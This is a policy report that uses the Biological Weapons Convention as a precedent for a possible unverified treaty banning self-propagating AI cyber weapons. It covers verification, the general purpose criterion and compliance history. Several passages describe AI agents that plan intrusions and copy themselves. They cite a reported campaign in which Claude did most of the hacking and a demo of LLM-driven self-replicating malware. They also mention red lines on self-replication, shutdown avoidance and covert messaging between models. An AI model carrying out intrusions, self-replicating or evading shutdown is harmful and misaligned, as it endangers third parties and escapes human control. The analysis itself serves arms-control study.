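# The Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for an unverified ban on self-propagating AI cyber weapons

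## The treaty, the weapons and the question

The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. It has 189 parties, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026).

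The Convention gives no party the right to enter another party's laboratories, and no international agency exists to do so for them. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's main drafters, ran a vast secret weapons programme while it was a party. *The Norm against Biological Weapons*, a unit of nonproliferation-elearning.eu's online course, describes how an American aid programme later made it possible to destroy the main production plant. The treaty survived the discovery of the Soviet programme, and nine more states have joined since 2017.

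Experts disagree about how much credit the Convention deserves. Richard Guthrie, who reports from the treaty's meetings, acknowledges in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that people often call it weak, but considers it a success that biological weapons never became widespread and credits the treaty with a major part in that. Brown and Friedman are more reserved in *A Cyber Warfare Convention*, pointing out that nobody has reliably estimated how many states would have given up such weapons, or never sought them, without a treaty.

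Software now poses a similar problem. An AI system that breaks into computers and copies itself from one to the next would spread somewhat like a disease and be at least as hard for an inspector to find as a germ. States that wanted to ban such systems would probably have to do so without verification, meaning agreed procedures, such as declarations and inspections, for checking that parties comply. The closest precedent is the Convention, which has been a binding but unverified ban for half a century.

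### From the Geneva Protocol to the Convention

Before 1972, international law dealt only with the use of biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925 and in force since 8 February 1928, prohibits the use in war of poison gas and of "bacteriological methods of warfare". It left states free to develop, manufacture and store both kinds of weapon.

The wording had a second weakness. The parties accepted the ban "as between themselves", which makes the Protocol a contract, as Zanders (2025) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*. A party may answer in kind if its enemy uses gas or germs, and it has no obligation under the Protocol to an enemy that never joined, a colony or an insurgent group. Many governments spelled this out in formal reservations when they ratified. The Protocol left stockpiles legal, and the right to retaliate gave governments an argument for having them.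 The Protocol still matters. It had 146 parties in April 2025, and Zanders notes that most countries and legal scholars now regard its ban as customary law, which binds even states that never joined.

The Convention closed both gaps. In Article I each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, or equipment for delivering them. The opening words mean that a party remains bound even if an enemy violates the treaty. Most states have since withdrawn their reservations to the Protocol. Article I does not list use among the forbidden acts, but a state could hardly use these weapons without first acquiring or retaining them, so UNODA says the treaty "effectively" prohibits use. The preamble, as reproduced by NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative,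 an American non-profit), also declares the aim of excluding such use completely.

UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* summarises the treaty's fifteen articles. Parties must destroy any weapons they hold or divert them to peaceful purposes, and must take the measures needed to enforce the ban at home. They must not help anyone else acquire the weapons. A party that suspects another of breaking the ban may ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

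These duties have little institutional support. The parties hold a review conference about every five years, and the next is in 2027. A secretariat in Geneva, the Implementation Support Unit, organises the meetings and collects the paperwork. It has four staff, one more than before 2022, according to its background paper *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ...* (2025). The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, by comparison, has an organisation in The Hague with several hundred employees and a system of regular inspections.

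Instead of inspections, the parties to the biological treaty agreed in 1986 to send one another yearly reports on subjects including high-security laboratories, defensive research programmes and unusual outbreaks of disease. Each government reports on itself, and many send nothing. As of September 2025, the most reports submitted for any one year was 113. The 2022 review conference set up a working group, which has been discussing stronger measures, including verification. The group decides by consensus, and according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), it had five negotiating days left after its August session. Those days are 7–11 December 2026.

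### Agents, toxins, worms and AI cyber agents

In this report, a biological agent is an organism that causes disease, such as a bacterium, virus or fungus. A toxin is a poison that an animal, plant or microorganism produces, or a synthetic equivalent of one. Either becomes a weapon when someone combines it with a means of delivery, and the target may be people, livestock or crops.

A toxin does not reproduce, so its harm depends on the dose. An organism multiplies inside its victim, and a contagious one, such as smallpox or plague, then spreads to others. Anthrax multiplies in the body but hardly ever passes from person to person. Lele (2025) recounts in *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* how German agents in the First World War gave anthrax to animals bound for the Allies from neutral countries, by injection or in contaminated sugar. A few thousand animals died, with little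 effect on the war. The Convention therefore covers poisons that do not reproduce, microbes that multiply in a victim but rarely spread to another, and microbes that spread from victim to victim.

The classic form of self-propagating code is the worm, a program that copies itself to other machines without a person directing each step. It runs on one computer, searches for others within reach, gets into them through a software flaw or a stolen password, and leaves a copy that repeats the search. Most worms also carry instructions to carry out on arrival, such as stealing files or damaging equipment. The best-known military example is Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010. *The Trouble with Cyber Arms Control* (Ford, 2010) says it apparently damaged Iran's uranium enrichment at Natanz.

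An AI cyber agent is an AI system that plans and carries out intrusions into computer systems with little or no human direction. A conventional worm repeats the methods its author wrote into it, whereas an AI agent can examine an unfamiliar machine, choose a way in and try another if the first fails. An agent does not have to spread. An operator can run it from a single computer and switch it off there. The weapon considered in this report is an AI agent that also copies itself. Unlike a small worm, it must either carry the large files that make up its model and find machines powerful enough to run them, or stay in contact with a model running elsewhere.

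Self-copying makes a weapon hard to aim because the attacker chooses only the first victims. Later victims depend on which people meet, or on which computers are connected and share the same flaw. With germs the uncertainty starts earlier, since wind, weather and sunlight affect how much of an agent survives release. Brown and Friedman add that many agents cannot be confined to a small target area and may return to harm the side that released them. Code can cause this blowback too, because armies, banks and hospitals in rival countries often run the same software.

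The siege of Caffa in Crimea is the standard old example of a disease escaping its target. In 1346 a Tartar army with plague in its ranks catapulted corpses over the city walls. According to Lele, residents who fled by sea are thought to have helped carry the Black Death to Italy, on ships full of rats with infected fleas. The rats could have spread the plague without the catapulted corpses, so the episode is better evidence of how little a besieging army could control where the plague went than of the weapon's power.

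Contagious agents and worms are hard to recall for a related reason. Either can start spreading again from one surviving copy, whereas a shell is spent when it explodes. Smallpox virus persists in scabs and on bedding after the patient has gone, and a worm can remain on a machine that nobody has cleaned. Eugene Kaspersky (2012), founder of the anti-virus company Kaspersky Lab, warned that adversaries can also clone and reprogram the tools of cyber warfare very easily.

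Unlike a natural virus, a worm can be programmed to expire on a set date, or to check what kind of machine it has reached before it does any damage. Software makers can also fix the flaw a worm depends on and distribute the fix worldwide in hours, although many owners are slow to install it. The limits programmed into a worm are only as reliable as the attacker's code, and an AI agent that changes its methods as it goes is harder to test in advance than a worm with a fixed routine.

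### Signing, non-use and non-possession

A weapons ban can achieve three things: states sign it, they do not use the weapon, and they do not possess it. People who praise or criticize the Convention often fail to distinguish between these, though the evidence for each is of a different kind.

Membership of the Convention is a matter of public record. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed it without ratifying, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. Joining is also cheap. UNODA estimates that Djibouti's share of the treaty's costs would be 21 dollars and Israel's 11,922. Because there are no inspectors to admit, a government that does not mean to keep the promise gives up little by joining. Brown and Friedman observe that politicians may have reasons to sign an agreement they do not intend to honour. A long list of members is therefore weak evidence about what the members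 do, and a state's absence from the list does not prove that it has a weapons programme.

Use is harder to hide, because people, animals or crops fall ill, though a deliberate outbreak can pass for a natural one. Lele gives Japan's attacks on China as the only fully documented modern use of biological weapons by a state, and those took place some three decades before the Convention opened for signature. No state is fully documented to have used these weapons since then, but states had mostly refrained before the treaty too, so it cannot be the only reason for their restraint.

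Possession is the hardest to judge from outside, because a stockpile or a production line can stay secret for years. A state's signature is also an unreliable guide to whether it has weapons. President Nixon ordered the destruction of the American biological arsenal in 1969, before the Convention existed. The Soviet Union signed the Convention and went on making weapons. Treaty inspections mainly serve to detect possession, so their absence ought to matter most here.

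This is even more true of code. Someone will eventually notice a worm that spreads widely, even if its author remains unknown. According to Kaspersky's company statement *CeBIT 2012* (2012), Stuxnet and a related spying program, Duqu, had both been running for some time before anyone found them, and they were found only by accident. A worm that sits unused on a government's own computers may never be noticed. Brown and Friedman write that an advanced cyber warfare base could look much like a college dormitory.

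### Who has made the comparison

People cited the biological treaty as a model for cyberspace well before AI agents could break into computer systems. Richard Clarke, who had advised three American presidents on counterterrorism and cyber security, called for a cyber arms control treaty in a speech in August 2010. He conceded that it would not be easy, but said "we have to try, just as we did with conventional weapons and bio weapons". At a conference in May 2012, Kaspersky argued that hackers could copy code such as Stuxnet and use it against power grids or banks, and that the only protection was international agreements like those on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

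Brown and Friedman, who quote both men, say the comparison is appealing because compliance with a cyber treaty would be very hard to check, and the biological and chemical treaties cover weapons that are almost as hard to check for. This is a fair account of why the precedent is interesting, but neither man gives that reason in the words they quote. Clarke thought deterrence unreliable because it is difficult to establish who carried out an attack. Kaspersky seems to have had in mind something close to the opposite of an unverified ban. In *Is An International Cyber Regulatory Agency Needed*, Stiennon reports a 2012 conversation in which Kaspersky reasoned that the world has treaties for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, with agencies that monitor them, and asked why it should not have the same for cyber. The premise is false for biological weapons, because no agency monitors that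 treaty.

*The Relationship Between the Biological Weapons Convention and Cybersecurity* (2015), from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, presents the Convention as a common model for handling dual use, where the same materials, skills or tools can serve peaceful or hostile ends. Biologists need dangerous microbes to make vaccines, and security engineers need attack code to test defences.

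Ford, then at the Hudson Institute in Washington, thought the parallel was an argument against a cyber treaty. Biotechnology is so widespread and so easy to hide that negotiators never agreed on a way to verify the Convention, and verification would be much harder for a weapon with no physical form. Ford did allow that a ban on "particularly indiscriminate or mass-disruptive techniques" might have some symbolic value, because it could establish a norm, a shared expectation about what states may do. Code that spreads by itself is an obvious candidate for such a ban.

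These proposals also differ in what they would forbid. Clarke's example, a promise not to attack other countries' banking networks, covers only use against one kind of target. Kaspersky wanted non-use treaties and an international organisation to investigate incidents. An unverified ban on developing or holding self-propagating AI agents would go further than Clarke's promise but would lack Kaspersky's investigators. It would depend on states giving up a weapon they could keep in secret, which is where the Convention's record is worst.

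## What the Convention bans and what a cyber ban would have to ban

States have to agree on what a weapon is before they can give it up. Under Article I of the Convention, whether a biological agent is unlawful depends on why a state holds it. The article does not name any specific disease or poison.

In NTI's copy of the text, the first clause covers "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production". It therefore covers a toxin whether it was extracted from castor beans or made in a lab, and a virus whether it was taken from a sick animal or assembled from synthetic DNA. The clause applies only to "types" and "quantities" that have no peaceful justification, and it gives prophylactic and protective work as examples of peaceful purposes. Prophylactic work prevents disease, chiefly through vaccines. Protective work includes testing masks and detectors.

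The second clause covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to spread such agents in war or for other hostile purposes. An ordinary crop sprayer is lawful, even though it could spread anthrax, because it was designed for something else.

Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion. A laboratory may lawfully grow anthrax bacteria to make a vaccine. If technicians put the same culture into a bomblet, a small bomb that a larger one scatters over a target, the state has broken both clauses, because it is keeping the bacteria for a hostile purpose and owns a device for spreading them. Quantity can also be evidence of a weapons programme, since the operators of a vaccine plant would struggle to justify tonnes of dried spores.

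Article II applies the same reasoning to existing weapons, which states must destroy or divert to peaceful purposes within nine months of the treaty's entry into force (treaty text from Kenya's Ministry of Interior, 2024). A state could therefore keep a fermenter that had grown bacteria for weapons and use it to make vaccines.

The criterion remains useful because it covers organisms that nobody could have made in 1972. Its weakness is that an outsider who found a vat of anthrax would have to infer its purpose from the amount, the strain, the equipment nearby and the secrecy around it. A programme that studies attacks to defend against them can look much like one that prepares them. PreventionWeb's *Biological Agents*, a reference page on hazards, also mentions grey areas where formulations and applications differ from those of the past. The Convention's list of forbidden acts omits research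 because negotiators dropped a ban on it from the British draft.

### Replicating agents and contagious agents

Article I of the Convention does not mention reproduction. Some of the agents it covers replicate and others do not, and only some pass from one person to another. The Convention is therefore a less direct precedent for a ban on worms than it would be if it specifically banned weapons that reproduce themselves.

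| Agent | Does it replicate? | Does it spread from person to person? |
|---|---|---|
| Botulinum toxin | No | No |
| Ricin | No | No |
| Anthrax | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Tularaemia | Yes | No |
| Plague | Yes | Yes, when it infects the lungs |
| Smallpox | Yes | Yes |
| Foot-and-mouth disease | Yes | No, but it spreads fast among cattle |

A single release can start an epidemic only with agents such as smallpox and plague, both of which the Soviet Union chose for its programme. But the Biological Weapons Convention treats everything in the table alike. The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers toxins, according to PreventionWeb.

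Software varies in a similar way. A program that wipes only the computer on which an operator installs it is like a toxin. An agent that copies itself around one company's network but cannot leave it is closer to anthrax. A worm that spreads from one organisation to the next is like smallpox. A ban on self-propagating AI agents would certainly cover the worm and exclude the wiping program. Its drafters would have to decide whether to cover the agent confined to one network. The Convention's drafters never faced that question because they banned the whole range.

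### What people have proposed for AI

The best-known proposal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, a non-profit. It was launched at the United Nations in September 2025 and has more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines", meaning things that AI must never do or that people must never do with it. The call does not specify any red lines. The questions and answers on its website give examples, but the campaign does not endorse any in particular.

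Two of the examples come close to a ban on self-propagating agents. One would prohibit AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The other would prohibit "the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". At a minimum, the second would cover fully autonomous attacks on well-defended infrastructure, the exploitation of unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them, and tools that let novices trick large numbers of people into revealing their passwords.

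Neither example quite fits a weapon that a state launches on purpose. A general who orders a self-copying agent into an enemy's network has authorised the copying and would say the release was controlled.

The wording on replication comes from people with a different main fear, which is that an AI system will escape its makers. The campaign credits the wording to senior Chinese and American scientists, and autonomous replication is one of the red lines in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The World Economic Forum (2025) likewise gives "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a limit on AI behaviour. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that work on AI risk in cyberspace has concentrated on misaligned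 superintelligence, and military ethicists on physical weapons such as armed robots, so an AI cyber weapon that does what its owners want falls outside both.

Later expert proposals have mostly left the gap open. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports on a closed meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries in London in December 2025. Its red lines on cyber-offensive capabilities are a ban on models that can hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking output, and strict limits on outside models' access to sensitive data and infrastructure. Self-replication came up in the discussion of losing control, alongside attempts to avoid shutdown. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a declaration by Stop the Race to Replace Humans that is open to public signature, has the broadest wording. It states that AI systems "must not be designed so that they can self-replicate",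 with no exception for copying that a government has authorised.

Governments have concentrated on testing and reporting. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They cited recent cases in which AI systems had gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They asked companies for mandatory testing, asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and suggested exploring an international institution that could "enable verification", but they did not propose banning any weapon. Three days later, *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, 2026) urged governments to open negotiations on international thresholds, but it prioritised limiting AI that improves itself and did not mention AI that copies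 itself.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft were among the companies that signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

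The signers promise a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, especially for dangerous misuse, including in cyberspace, and for loss of control. They also promise to publish non-sensitive findings and share warnings of serious incidents. Developers promise to disclose known risks, support outside evaluation "where appropriate", and install mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control". The shutdown commitment would therefore not cover an agent that had already copied itself onto other people's computers.

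In the Paris Call, states promise nothing about the cyber weapons they build, and the text has no rule on propagation. Stanciuc adds that it sets no shared risk limits, and reports CeSIA's complaint that it cannot be enforced. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version list verification among the matters that need immediate results, but the Canadian version omits the word.

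As of early December 2026, less than four weeks before the Red Lines campaign's deadline, no international agreement bans self-propagating AI agents. The campaign cites the Convention as evidence that rivals can agree on a ban even at the height of a cold war, but it wants any AI treaty to have auditable verification and an independent oversight body, both of which the Convention lacks.

The laws of war restrict states' use of such agents but, like the Geneva Protocol, restrict only use. Tsagourias and Biggio (2022), in *The Regulation of Cyber Weapons*, explain that a weapon is unlawful if its user cannot aim it at a military target or limit its effects on civilians. They recommend that attackers be able to track malware as it spreads, and that the malware be able to destroy or deactivate itself. A worm can be lawful under this test. They regard Stuxnet as discriminating because it deactivated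 itself unless it found a particular kind of industrial control software, and did little to the other computers it reached.

### Banning a property or banning a purpose

Article I of the Convention forbids parties to hold any biological agent or toxin for hostile purposes, so no biological weapon is lawful for them. A ban on propagation would prohibit only one property of a cyber weapon and leave the rest of offensive hacking lawful. Governments could still collect software flaws, train operators and send AI agents into one another's networks, as long as the agents did not copy themselves.

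A ban on self-propagation would still let states use AI agents for extensive hacking. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes a hacking campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's model, Claude, did an estimated 80–90 percent of the work without human guidance, from scouting targets to extracting data. The paper does not describe the model copying itself, so a propagation ban would not have applied. It also notes that one operator can run hundreds or thousands of agents at once. A state could run these agents from its own servers to get some of a worm's reach and still be able to switch them off.

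States might find a ban on self-propagating weapons easier to accept than a ban on all cyber weapons, because they would give up less. But they would also keep the people, tools and secret stock of software flaws they could use to build the banned weapons. Under the Convention, a weapons team posing as vaccine researchers has to explain its equipment and choice of strains. A military hacking unit under a propagation ban would have a legitimate reason to possess almost everything it needed to cheat.

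In principle, a weapon's properties, such as self-propagation, are easier to establish than its purpose. Tsagourias and Biggio, drawing on work by Trey Herr, divide malware into three parts: a propagation method that carries it to the target, an exploit that uses a flaw to get in, and a payload that does what the attacker wants. An analyst who obtains a conventional worm can look for the code that spreads it, although Tsagourias and Biggio warn that separating the functions is extremely difficult in practice.

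An AI agent may have no such code to find. Researchers from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and other institutions have demonstrated a worm that uses a language model to find weaknesses, devise attacks and spread across networks, according to Digital Watch's *Study warns of self-replicating AI malware using real-time reasoning*. A general-purpose model that can break into a computer and move files could probably copy itself there if someone told it to and the computer were powerful enough. A treaty that banned every system "capable of" replicating might therefore cover the leading commercial models. If it banned only systems designed or instructed to replicate, inspectors would again have to judge intentions.

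Article I's reference to quantities would not help a cyber ban either. A state needs a large stock of anthrax for a large attack, but anyone with one copy of a program can make more at will.

### A worm that repairs computers

Suppose a government agency writes a program that enters vulnerable computers through a known flaw, installs the patch for it, and uses each computer to find others. A worm called Welchia did roughly this in 2003. It removed another worm, Blaster, from Windows machines and tried to install Microsoft's patch, but its search for new machines clogged networks.

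A rule modelled on Article I would allow the agency's program because its purpose is protective, just as the Convention would allow a live vaccine that spread from animal to animal. But the agency could attach a destructive payload to the parts of the program that spread and break into computers. Other governments would have only the agency's assurance that it did not intend to do so.

A propagation ban would forbid a self-spreading program even if an agency released it to fix vulnerable computers. States would lose a defensive tool, but probably not an important one, because software makers already send fixes from their own servers to customers who have agreed to receive them. A program that alters computers without their owners' knowledge may also break some of them.

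Tsagourias and Biggio consider another approach, reasoning that if the payload is what makes malware a weapon, arms control should focus on payloads rather than on propagation or exploits. Such a treaty would permit the repair worm. It would also permit a worm with no payload, even though Welchia caused disruption simply by spreading.

The Red Lines example on self-replication leaves open whose authorisation counts. If the agency's approval is enough, the repair worm is lawful, but so is a destructive worm that a general has approved. If the owner of every computer has to agree, both worms are unlawful, though a company could still run software that copies itself around its own network. A ban meant to stop military worms would have to require the owners' consent.

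### Whether code harms the way a germ does

Some lawyers doubt that code belongs in the same legal category as germs. Defense One's *Should Cyber Arms Be Treated Like Bioweapons?* discusses a 2019 paper by Jeffrey Biller and Michael Schmitt, who argue that computer code is not a weapon or a "means of warfare" because it cannot inflict damage directly. They say a biological agent does so "beyond question", whereas the harm from code comes from the system it has infected, as when Stuxnet made Iranian equipment spin until it broke. Biller and Schmitt therefore class cyber capabilities as possible "methods of warfare". The prevailing view, given in an expert study called the Tallinn Manual 2.0, is that cyber capabilities can be weapons.

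The Defense One article disputes this contrast, arguing that biological agents also do harm indirectly. Much of the harm in severe smallpox comes from the patient's own immune system overreacting to the virus, and a weak health service makes an outbreak worse. States outlawed such agents for their combined direct and indirect effects. This is a good reply because it means indirect harm alone cannot distinguish code from germs. Tsagourias and Biggio also count indirect damage, and classify Stuxnet as a weapon on that basis.

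The dispute matters less for a new treaty than for existing law, because states can define what a new treaty bans. Article I already applies to bacteria in a flask that have not yet harmed anyone.

The article also questions the comparison on other grounds. It argues that states banned biological weapons because they feared what such weapons do to people and societies, and that cyber operations had not aroused fears of anything so "grave, gruesome, and repugnant". The article was written before AI agents could carry out most of an intrusion themselves. The leaders who issued the September 2026 statement were clearly worried about such agents, but their concern was keeping AI under human control. Neither their statement nor the Paris Call expresses revulsion at a cyber weapon comparable to that in the Convention's preamble, which calls the use of germs as weapons "repugnant to the conscience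 of mankind".

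## How well the ban has held, and the two main explanations

Few states have ever tried to build biological weapons. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), count about two dozen countries that have had an organised programme at some point since 1900. Seven had one between the two world wars. The number of programmes running at once peaked at ten in the late 1970s, shortly after the Convention took effect.

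Some of the ten states counted at the peak had not joined the treaty, so they were not breaking it. China became a party only in 1984, but it had an offensive programme (organised work on weapons for use) from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, according to the U.S. State Department's *2025 arms control treaty compliance report* (2025). North Korea, which the State Department believes has had some capability since at least the 1960s, joined in 1987. Still, the treaty did not end weapons work quickly.

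### Programmes and uses since 1900

Most of the programmes employed fewer than 100 people, relied on crude means of delivery and never produced an effective weapon. Cross and Carus know of only two states, the United States and the Soviet Union, that learned to spread biological agents on a large scale. The Soviet programme was by far the largest, employing tens of thousands of people and lasting more than six decades.

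States have used biological weapons even more rarely than they have built them. Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War are still the only large-scale case. The white-minority government of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, and apartheid South Africa both secretly used biological agents against guerrillas. Most of what outsiders know about such covert attacks comes from disclosures made years later. Cross and Carus conclude that small attacks of this kind have achieved little or nothing.

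Iraq signed the Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991. In the meantime it hid a weapons programme behind legitimate pharmaceutical research. *The Illogic of the Biological Weapons Taboo* (McCauley and Payne, 2010) recounts that the rest of the world discovered the programme only when inspectors entered the country after the 1991 Gulf War.

The Rhodesian, South African and Iraqi programmes had all ended by the 1990s. Cross and Carus attribute this largely to changes of regime. That explanation fits Rhodesia and South Africa better than Iraq, where Saddam Hussein stayed in power until 2003 and the programme ended after a military defeat, with United Nations inspectors in the country. In all three countries, these events seem to have mattered more than the treaty or a reassessment of how useful the weapons were.

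The count of two dozen is probably too low, since intelligence agencies have a poor record on biological weapons. During the Second World War, the Allies overestimated how advanced Germany's programme was and had almost no idea how large Japan's was. American intelligence later grossly underestimated the Soviet effort. Cross and Carus think agencies today would be largely unable to detect a small covert programme.

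Lists of suspects, however, tend to be too long. McCauley and Payne cite an estimate by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, that 14 states had active research programmes, including Algeria, Cuba, India, Pakistan and Taiwan. Fifteen years later, Cross and Carus start with two current programmes, Russia's and North Korea's, and describe the accusations against Egypt and Israel as credible but dated. Some governments may have stopped work, but much of the difference probably comes from stricter standards of proof, so the two figures do not show that a dozen states disarmed.

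### What governments allege today

In April 2025 the State Department accused two parties of violating the Convention outright. It assessed that Russia has an offensive programme, and that the Soviet one "was absorbed, not dismantled". It cited costly renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, where Soviet scientists once turned viruses into weapons, and Russia's failure to disclose the military sites in any of its yearly declarations. Neither point proves that anyone is making weapons there now, because a country with a real defensive programme might also renovate an old virology institute and keep quiet about it.

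According to the same findings, North Korea has a dedicated national programme and can genetically alter organisms. It has sent the other parties one declaration, in 1990, stating that it had nothing to report.

The findings on Iran and China are weaker. American officials believe that Iran still intends to research biological agents for offensive purposes and could turn its public health work into a weapons capability if its leaders gave the order. The officials do not know whether those leaders have told anyone to keep that option open. They also worry about Chinese military research on marine toxins, and they have no evidence that China ever destroyed what it made in an earlier programme that it has never admitted to. Cross and Carus note that even if Iran and China were included, the number of current programmes would be low by historical standards.

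The State Department publishes its conclusions but little of the evidence behind them. Readers have some reason for caution, because the United States missed most of the Soviet programme and, in 2003, invaded Iraq partly over biological weapons that Iraq no longer had.

There may now be a new case of use, involving a toxin. In February 2026, five European governments declared that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, had very probably died of poisoning. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) reports that the five countries' national laboratories found epibatidine in samples from his body. Epibatidine is a toxin from South American frogs and does not occur naturally in Russia. The five governments accused Russia of violating both the chemical and the biological weapons treaties.

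Russia had said that Navalny died of natural causes, and its officials dismissed the new finding as "necro-propaganda", according to Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026). Britain later sanctioned Russians it links to the toxin's development, according to the UK government's *UK sanctions Russians developing chemical weapons used to kill Alexei Navalny*. Several laboratories agreed on the substance, so the identification looks reliable. The case against the Russian state is circumstantial but strong, because Navalny was in its custody.

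Russia makes accusations of its own. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Russian Defence Ministry accused Ukraine of violating the Convention. The ministry cited newly declassified American papers, including a map of Ukrainian laboratories where scientists had studied the organisms behind plague, anthrax and Ebola. Under the general purpose criterion, such research is very weak evidence of a violation, because public health laboratories around the world study dangerous organisms.

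An incident in Russia a few months later is just as ambiguous. A worker at a plague laboratory died of pneumonia, and the authorities initially monitored nearly 200 of her contacts. Russia denied that she had plague or that there had been an accident (Young, 2026, *Russia says lab worker didn’t die of plague*), and the World Health Organization asked for more information. Russia's anti-plague institutes have helped to prevent outbreaks, but they also supported the Soviet weapons programme, so a worker's death there arouses suspicion whether or not anything illegal was going on.

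The ban has therefore held better against use than against possession. Nearly every state has signed it, and no state is known to have used germs on a large scale since 1945, although a few have used biological agents or toxins covertly on a small scale. But the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was a party, and the United States believes that two parties have programmes now.

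### The American decision of 1969

Historians know more about why the United States gave up its biological weapons than about almost any other such decision. The programme was at its height in 1969, with about 3,000 staff. On 28 May that year, in National Security Study Memorandum 59, the Nixon administration ordered a review of its policy on chemical and biological warfare. A formal decision followed on 25 November, according to the document list in the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*. Nixon announced the same day that the country would renounce "any form of deadly biological weapons that either kill or incapacitate". He extended the renunciation to toxins in February 1970.

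According to McCauley and Payne, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought biological weapons were too unpredictable to be of much use for retaliation or deterrence and would be most valuable in a surprise attack. A country that has just been attacked wants to hit back promptly and with a known effect, but germs take days to make people ill, and the result depends on the weather and on how well the other side protects itself. A country planning a surprise attack can at least wait for suitable weather.

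Biological weapons added little to the power of the United States, which could already retaliate far more reliably with nuclear weapons, but they could greatly strengthen a country that had none. Officials saw them as a poor nation's weapon of mass destruction and worried about how vulnerable American cities would be. McCauley and Payne put the cost of a small anthrax laboratory at about 220,000 dollars, whereas a nuclear programme costs billions. As long as the richest military power kept biological weapons, other governments had reason to think they were worth having. By giving them up, the United States might discourage rivals from acquiring a cheap weapon that could hurt it badly.

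The administration also faced public pressure, though much of it concerned chemical weapons. American forces had used tear gas and herbicides on a massive scale in Vietnam, and a large majority in the United Nations General Assembly condemned the American view that the Geneva Protocol allowed this. Accidents during the testing and transport of poison weapons added to the pressure, and Congress held hearings. People tended to think of chemical and biological weapons together, so bad publicity about one affected the other. Public anger helps explain why the administration took up the subject, but it explains the outcome less well, because Nixon kept the chemical arsenal and gave up the biological one.

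The weapons had not failed technically. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the American programme, points out that Nixon ended the programme just when 25 years of effort had paid off. Between May 1971 and May 1972 the Defense Department destroyed its stocks at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. They included 220 pounds of dried anthrax bacteria, 804 pounds of dried tularaemia bacteria, thousands of gallons of liquid virus and tens of thousands of filled munitions. The government also halved the research budget, from 20 million to 10 million dollars a year, and limited the work to defence.

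A case study of the decision, summarised in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013), found a mixture of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal causes. The military argument nevertheless seems to have been a major reason for the decision. It also fits Britain and France, which, Cross and Carus write, abandoned biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones for deterrence, as the United States did. All the Western programmes had ended by the close of the 1960s, before the Convention existed.

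### Low military value

Cross and Carus think the same reasoning explains most of the restraint since then. In their view, states have avoided biological weapons mainly because the weapons are not much use in war, and less because of any moral objection. Governments readily outlaw weapons they do not want, particularly if doing so gains them diplomatic standing. On this account, the treaty and the norm are largely results of the restraint, although Cross and Carus accept that both reinforce it.

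Part of the argument is that a contagious agent can spread back to the state that released it. Cross and Carus expect that the experience of COVID-19 has made governments even less willing to take that risk. Germ weapons are also a poor deterrent for parties to the Convention. A state can deter an enemy only with a weapon the enemy knows about, and no party can announce that it has germ weapons without admitting to a violation. A secret arsenal also brings no prestige.

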